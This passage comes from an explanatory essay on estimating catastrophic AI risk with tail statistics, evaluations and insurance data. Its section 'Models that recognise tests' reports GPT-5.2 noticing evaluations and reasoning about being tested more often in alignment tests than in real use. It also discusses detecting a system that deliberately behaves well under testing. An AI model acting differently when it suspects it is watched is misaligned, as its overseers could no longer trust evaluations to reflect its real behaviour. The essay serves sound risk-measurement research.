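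A query that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of showing no failures in 100 outputs, which makes its estimated score minus infinity. To avoid this, the likelihood should use the failure counts, or the evaluator could estimate p by importance sampling. Rewordings of one query are not independent, so the analyst should resample whole groups of related queries when calculating standard errors. A coefficient for one model version gives no information about the next version, although a coefficient for tool access might still apply.

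None of the evaluation papers described above fits such a regression. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, do compare a model's whole distribution of responses under different conditions. They also propose assigning a cost C_i to each response and calculating the expected loss, Σ p_i C_i. This is a useful step towards measuring harm, but the expected loss is an average, and they note that repeated sampling may miss tail events.

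### From behaviour to damage

The tail of elicitation scores differs from the tail of harm, because a query that almost always causes a trivial behaviour still gets a very high score. ξ also depends on the scale of the score. In the invented example, ξ is 0 for ψ but about −0.22 for the elicitation probability p, because p can't exceed 1. We can't tell from either value whether the resulting losses have a finite mean.

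To estimate harm, the analyst needs another factor:

yearly number of incidents above x = yearly uses × P(failure) × P(severity > x, given failure)

Suppose people use a system a billion times a year and it fails once in a million uses, or 1,000 times a year. If one failure in 10,000 causes more than $100 million in damage, such an incident happens about once in 10 years. If one failure in 10 million does, it happens about once in 10,000 years. An evaluation may estimate the failure rate to within a factor of two and still not distinguish between these two cases, whose incident rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

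The last factor depends on what happens outside the model. Someone may notice the error, a bank may reverse the payment, or other systems may copy the mistake. The same behaviour can therefore be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another, and the settings where it is disastrous may be too rare to appear in the evaluation.

Response length is unusual among scores because it converts easily into money. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a response of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents. But the limit on length also limits the cost of each response, so a catastrophic loss would have to come from many responses at once.

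The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes there is a "catastrophe detector" that flags actions that would have catastrophic consequences. The organisation hopes to analyse a model's internal structure to estimate how likely the model is to trigger the detector, without having to find an input that does so. But it does not yet know how to build an adequate detector, and its estimation methods had not outperformed importance sampling in its experiments.

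### Grader errors and changing use

When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make the estimated failure rate far too high. Suppose one output in 100,000 is a real failure, and a grader catches every failure but also flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs. Among a million outputs, it would flag about 10 real failures and 1,000 harmless outputs. Counting every flagged output as a failure would then give an estimate about 100 times the true rate.

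Importance sampling can make this worse. In the earlier example, each real failure had a weight of 1/5,000. A harmless output that is equally likely under both models has a weight of 1, so if it is wrongly flagged, it counts as much as 5,000 real failures. People should therefore check the flagged outputs with the largest weights, and also check a sample of unflagged outputs for missed failures.

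A successful forecast doesn't rule out grader error. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so their correlation of 0.91 shows that the simulation predicted what the graders would flag. If the graders missed the same kind of deception both times, the forecast would look accurate but be too low.

Failure rates also depend heavily on the prompts. In one case from Angell and colleagues, rewording a query raised the estimated failure probability of Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. Eshra and colleagues found that changing the prompt distribution shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and they caution that their figures do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

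Real use can change in similar ways after release, as people find new applications, connect new tools or search for weaknesses. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. Williams and colleagues tested real changes between deployments, but warn that their results do not show the method would still work if models' capabilities suddenly expanded. Recent conversations can't include requests that only a more capable model would attract.

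### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. To measure how obvious those signs are, Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify records of its behaviour as tests or real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file format often revealed that a record came from a test.

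A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that knowledge. The model's written reasoning provides more direct evidence. GPT-5.2 wrote that it might be in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment evaluations, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. An automated monitor also judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployments.

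If a system can recognise tests, a tail estimate based on evaluation data could be far too low. Suppose a system never fails when it classifies a conversation as a test and otherwise fails once in 1,000 runs. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will fail about once in 100,000 evaluation runs, but its failure rate in deployment will be about 95 times as high. Running the same tests more times would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

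Simulated deployment reduces this problem because the prompts are real. On all three of the study's measures of test awareness, the rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Realism is harder to achieve for agents, whose actions depend on files and online services. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool responses. When the simulating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick the real record chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

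The Alignment Research Center suggests that tail estimates could help expose a system that deliberately behaves well in tests. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it would be more likely than a harmless system to behave catastrophically in tests. The difference might be too small for ordinary testing to reveal, but a method that could estimate very small probabilities might detect it. This would require a reliable way to detect catastrophic behaviour, and the system would have to mistake tests for real use at least some of the time.

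## From a fitted tail to the probability of a catastrophe

A fitted GPD gives a probability for losses of any size, including losses far larger than any on record. Far into the tail, multiplying the loss by m multiplies the exceedance probability by about:

m^(−1/ξ)

Losses above a threshold 1,000 times higher are less frequent by a factor of 100,000 at ξ = 0.6, 1,000 at ξ = 1 and 100 at ξ = 1.5. If one AI incident a year costs more than $100 million, an incident above $100 billion would happen about once in 100,000 years at ξ = 0.6, once in 1,000 years at ξ = 1 and once in a century at ξ = 1.5. With 50 exceedances, an estimate of ξ = 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.23. The factor is 128 million at one standard error below that estimate and 4,100 at one standard error above it.

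### What counts as catastrophic

The catastrophic level of MIT FutureTech's severity scale starts at $100 billion for financial loss and at one million deaths for physical harm. For physical harm, it also includes threats to humanity's existence. An event that kills eight billion people is 8,000 times as severe as one that kills one million. It would be 8,000 times less likely at ξ = 1, and about 3.2 million times less likely at ξ = 0.6. An estimate of "catastrophic risk" therefore means little unless it specifies the number of deaths or dollars.

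Insurers use a much lower threshold. Trout and colleagues call losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more "catastrophic". They expect private insurers to be able to absorb losses up to the low tens of billions, and call anything well beyond that a societal-scale risk. They also estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused an economic slowdown. Incident records mostly contain direct losses, so an analyst should say whether their own estimate includes indirect harm.

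### When harm has a ceiling

As noted earlier, a ceiling on harm, such as the world's population, makes the mean finite even if the fitted ξ is above 1. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to use the GPD while respecting such a limit. If L is the smallest loss of interest and H is the largest possible loss, they convert each loss y to:

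z = L − H × log((H − y)/(H − L))

For losses much smaller than H, z is almost equal to y. As y approaches H, z grows without limit, so a GPD with no upper limit can describe it. The analyst fits the GPD to the converted losses and then reverses the conversion to calculate the mean of the original losses.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, apply this to 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. They scale each death toll to today's population and set H at 7.2 billion. For conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, they estimate ξ at 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. Reversing the conversion gives a mean of about 37 million deaths, compared with a sample average of 17.7 million. Putting their published ξ and σ into their formula gives about 30 million, which is still 1.7 times the sample average. Raising H to 9 billion increases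 their mean only to 40 million.

Unlike world population, the ceiling on financial losses is not well known. The table gives the mean excess for the earlier invented example, with ξ = 1.5 and σ = $2 million, under two ceilings and three ways of imposing them.

| Treatment of the ceiling | Ceiling of $1 billion | Ceiling of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove larger losses and rescale the rest | $20.5 million | $238 million |
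| Taleb and Cirillo's conversion | $28.5 million | $320 million |
| Count larger losses as equal to the ceiling | $32.4 million | $359 million |

The method changes the mean by a factor of at most 1.6, while the choice of ceiling changes it more than elevenfold.

A ceiling also does little to reduce the probability of near-total destruction. Under the fitted war model, about one in 930 conflicts above the threshold would kill at least 90% of the world's population, compared with about one in 520 without the ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb report an average gap of 9.6 years between conflicts with at least 500,000 scaled deaths, so their model implies a 90% loss about once in 5,600 years. The probability that everyone dies is exactly zero, but only because the conversion keeps every loss below H.

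### Does the tail thin out before extinction?

Some analysts argue that power laws overstate extinction risk because real tails become thinner as losses approach their maximum. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* makes this case with estimates of yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000. In the worst year, conflict killed about 1% of the world's population, so extinction would be about 100 times as severe as anything in the data.

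The analysis first fits 111 types of distribution to the worst 10% of years. The median estimate of the yearly extinction probability is zero, the GPD gives 0.035%, and the 95th percentile of the estimates is about 5%. The last figure is implausible, since humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries. The analysis then fits power laws to successively higher parts of the tail:

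| Data used | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Worst 48% of years | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Years with deaths above about 0.1% of the population | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst 32 years | about 9 in a trillion |

It gives the most weight to the worst years because they are closest to extinction, and says we should expect the tail to thin because deaths can't exceed the population.

That limit can't explain the thinning in these data, which begins at about 0.1% of the population. Even at 1%, Taleb and Cirillo's conversion changes the death toll by only 0.5%. Something else, such as the cost of fighting or the reach of weapons, must have kept wars from growing, and it may not limit other kinds of catastrophe.

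The 32 worst years are also weaker evidence than they seem. The highest death rates come from the first half of the 17th century, the time of the Thirty Years' War, and consecutive years of one war are not independent. To correct for missing records, the analysis multiplies recorded deaths from that period by about 12, based on a historian's rough guess. Without this correction, the worst years fall in the two world wars.

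Other data give a much heavier tail. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that, among catastrophes that killed at least 1% of the population, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the death rate, as it would be with ξ = 1. A 1% loss occurs about twice a century and a 10% loss about once every 500 years. Extrapolating to 100% would give one extinction every 5,000 years.

A power law for deaths must fail somewhere, but the data do not show where. A tail that thins within the recorded range could flatten again beyond it, so assuming it keeps thinning is also an extrapolation. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* acknowledges this possibility but considers a steeper tail just as hard to rule out. Cirillo and Taleb argue that ancient wars could not spread around the world but modern ones could. The reply is that weapons improved throughout the 600 years of recorded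 wars and the tail still looks thin. But nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 of those years, so the record contains little evidence about wars fought with them.

### Mechanisms with no recorded examples

Past AI incidents may not include an example of the process that would cause a catastrophe. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Losses from earlier chatbots contain little information about the harm attackers could do with such a model.

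A single power law can also conflict with someone's beliefs about a new mechanism. Suppose an analyst expects 0.05 extinction events from AI this century. With ξ = 0.6, losses at least one-tenth as large are 46 times as frequent, so the analyst should also expect 2.3 events that kill at least 10% of humanity. Someone who thinks a hostile superintelligent system would kill either everyone or no one would reject that conclusion. Their estimate concerns a separate process, so a curve fitted to ordinary incidents cannot confirm or refute it.

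Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models one such process. A control parameter *a* varies at random. While *a* is below a critical value *c*, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Once *a* passes *c*, the system jumps to a distant state and causes a loss *Y*. Perrier doesn't specify what *a* measures, but suggests computing resources, a system's agency or the intensity of attacks on it.

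The main theorem assumes that the loss becomes infinitely large as a approaches c from above. One formula with this property is Y = k(a − c)^(−m), where k and m are positive constants. A loss above y then requires a to fall within a narrow band:

c < a < c + (k/y)^(1/m)

If a is about equally likely to fall anywhere near c, the probability that it lands in the band is proportional to y^(−1/m). This is a power law with ξ = m, even if a itself has a thin tail. Perrier concludes that bounding the probability of a very large loss is effectively the same as bounding the probability of crossing c. But the band narrows as y increases, so the probability of crossing c is only an upper bound, and may be far too high for the largest losses.

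Perrier's working example, a "fold" model, does not satisfy the theorem's assumption that losses are infinite at the threshold. In this model, the distance to the new state grows as √(a − c), so losses are smallest just past the threshold c. A very large loss requires a to go far beyond c, and losses follow a power law only if a does.

The model still shows a limitation of incident data. If every recorded incident occurred below c, we can't learn from the records where c is or how bad a crossing would be. The upper bound could be useful if developers found a measurable a and could keep it well below c, but nobody has yet identified such a parameter for AI.

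Adding time or capability as a covariate doesn't solve the problem. In an invented example, suppose ξ is 0.6 at the end of the record and appears to rise by 0.03 a year, with a standard error of 0.05 for the trend. The projected ξ ten years later is 0.9, but uncertainty in the trend alone gives a 95% interval of −0.08 to 1.88. The lower end implies a maximum possible loss, while at the upper end a loss 1,000 times larger is only 39 times less likely.

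Capability covariates can move outside the range of the data even sooner. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model applied to systems two years newer than its data would extrapolate across six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. A smooth trend would also miss a threshold like Perrier's.

### Many losses from one failure

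A catastrophe need not involve an enormous loss for any one user, since a defect in a shared model can hurt thousands at once. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, represent this with a shared shock that occurs with probability q. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches:

q(1 − q) × (expected loss in a shock − expected ordinary loss)²

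Suppose each of 10,000 customers loses an average of $1,000 in an ordinary year and $100,000 in a shock year, and that the probability of a shock year, q, is 1%. The expected loss is $1,990 per customer, but the standard deviation of the average loss per customer stays near $9,850 however many customers there are. If losses were independent, it would shrink towards zero as the number of customers grew.

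In a shock year, the customers together lose $1 billion. A severity model fitted to individual losses from ordinary years could have a thin tail and show no sign of this risk, and there would be a 90% chance that ten years of records contained no shock. Capping individual losses doesn't remove the problem. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, which raises the maximum total loss.

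*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why shared AI models are harder to insure than hurricanes. A hurricane has an external cause and a measurable intensity, whereas a shared model can fail because of a bad update, a security flaw or a regulator's order to withdraw it, and none of these has an obvious severity scale. The paper reviews 26 insurance products and exclusions and finds no public product covering losses that accumulate across many insured companies.

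### Borrowed distributions

Scenario models are meant to represent chains of events that have not yet happened. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) divides a delivery business into demand forecasting, warehouse picking and final delivery. Each stage has its own distribution of losses or delays. The analyst replaces one stage's distribution with an AI version, simulates the whole chain many times, and compares the totals with and without AI.

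The simulation also needs an assumption about how failures in different stages are related. This can be specified with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. Suppose two stages each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an extreme failure. If they are independent, both fail once in a million runs. Under a Gumbel copula with its dependence parameter set to 2, both fail about once in 1,700 runs. Without data on joint failures, the analyst has to choose between such assumptions by judgement.

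Because AI data are scarce, Perrier suggests borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process and updating it as AI data arrive. This works best for common failures, which soon show whether the borrowed distribution fits. For catastrophes, the choice of lookalike largely determines the answer:

| Source of the borrowed shape | ξ | Chance of a loss 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Economic losses from European climate disasters | 0.40 | 1 in 32 million |
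| Historical catastrophes that killed at least 1% of people | about 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cyber losses in earlier studies | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1 in 139 to 1 in 58 |
| Wars, before applying the population ceiling | 1.59 | 1 in 77 |

Perrier also proposes adding a small chance of an extreme failure to an ordinary distribution:

P(loss > x) = (1 − ε) × P_ordinary(loss > x) + ε × P_extreme(loss > x)

Here ε is the share of incidents that come from the extreme component. Perrier suggests that experts choose both ε and the component's ξ. Invented group A from earlier has 20 incidents a year above $1 million, σ = $0.8 million and ξ = 0.2. Without an extreme component, an excess above $100 billion would occur about once in 5 × 10^20 years. The table shows how adding different extreme components changes this return period.

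| Extreme component | ε = 1 in 1,000 | ε = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.5, σ = $100 million | 13 million years | 1.3 billion years |
| ξ = 1, σ = $100 million | 50,000 years | 5 million years |
| ξ = 1, σ = $100 billion | 100 years | 10,000 years |

The ordinary distribution contributes essentially nothing to these figures. A realistic number of incidents also could not show which value of ε is right. In a sample of 200, the chance of seeing no incident from the extreme component is 82% with the larger ε and 99.8% with the smaller one, so seeing none would favour the smaller value by a factor of only 1.2.

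The mixture is still useful because the analyst has to state these assumptions to use it. Presenting the result as an estimate from incident data would be misleading.

### How insurers manage without claims data

Insurers already sell AI cover, but Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any product they reviewed. They report that a companion study compared coverage with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relationship between the two. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's performance, although the study recorded no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent type of incident.

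Policy limits let insurers avoid much of the tail problem. Leung and colleagues list limits of $25 million and $50 million for two AI liability products. In the earlier example with ξ = 1.5 and σ = $2 million, a policy that covers up to $25 million of each excess would pay an average of about $6.8 million per excess. That figure is the same whether the largest possible loss is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so the price of such a policy contains little information about catastrophic risk.

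Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Companies may also lack the assets to pay for all the harm they could cause, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. Trout proposes requiring major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer that they would jointly own. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream AI models while these losses remain uninsurable. Such exclusions may be prudent, but they would also keep many losses from shared models out of future claims data.

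Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use catastrophe scenarios and evaluation scores in place of claims data, treating the scores as "quasi-actuarial data". As with any evaluation, the insurer would still have to estimate the damage each failure would cause.

Xu and colleagues try to estimate that damage from records of agents' actions. Fixed rules convert each action record, together with the customer's assets and the contract terms, into an expected claim. The researchers set the dollar scale using 31 public cases. In a simulated portfolio, the average error was $17,700 when every customer was charged the same and $569 when prices were based on these records. But the rules also generated the losses used in the test, so this is weak evidence of accuracy on real claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which Xu and colleagues say supports the labels' validity but not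 the size of the losses.

Their simulations show the danger of pricing mainly on expected loss. When premiums also included a full charge for the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, they covered claims and costs in 79.8% of cases, up from 4.5%, although fewer customers bought cover. Even this charge would not protect an insurer against a much rarer shock that the simulations left out.

### Reporting the estimate

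A report on catastrophic risk should let readers separate what the records support from what the analyst has assumed. It could do this in four steps:

1. **State the range of the data.** Give the threshold, the number of independent exceedances and the largest verified loss. If the largest loss is $100 million and the target is $100 billion, say that the estimate extrapolates 1,000-fold.
2. **Give the interval within the fitted model.** Use profile likelihood, and say that the interval assumes that the GPD is correct and that the process stays the same.
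3. **Show results under other tails.** Besides varying the threshold, fit the model with and without a ceiling, and with at least one thinner and one heavier tail. Report each result, because an average could hide a disagreement of many orders of magnitude.
4. **Report judgements separately.** List the assumed probability of new mechanisms and shared failures, the harm each would cause, and who supplied the figures.

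For the fourth step, an analyst could use a survey like MIT FutureTech's, in which experts divided 100 points among five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks. The published heatmap shows the average across experts, but a risk report should also show how much they disagreed.

The final estimate then has two visible parts:

yearly number above x = number from the fitted tail + number from judged scenarios

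Suppose the fitted tail comes from invented group B, with 20 incidents a year, σ = $0.4 million and ξ = 0.6. It implies an excess above $100 billion about once in 21 million years. If experts judge that a new mechanism would cause such a loss once in 10,000 years, the combined return period is also about 10,000 years. Even if the fitted rate were a hundred times higher, the combined rate would rise by only about 5%, so further work should go into testing the experts' assumptions.
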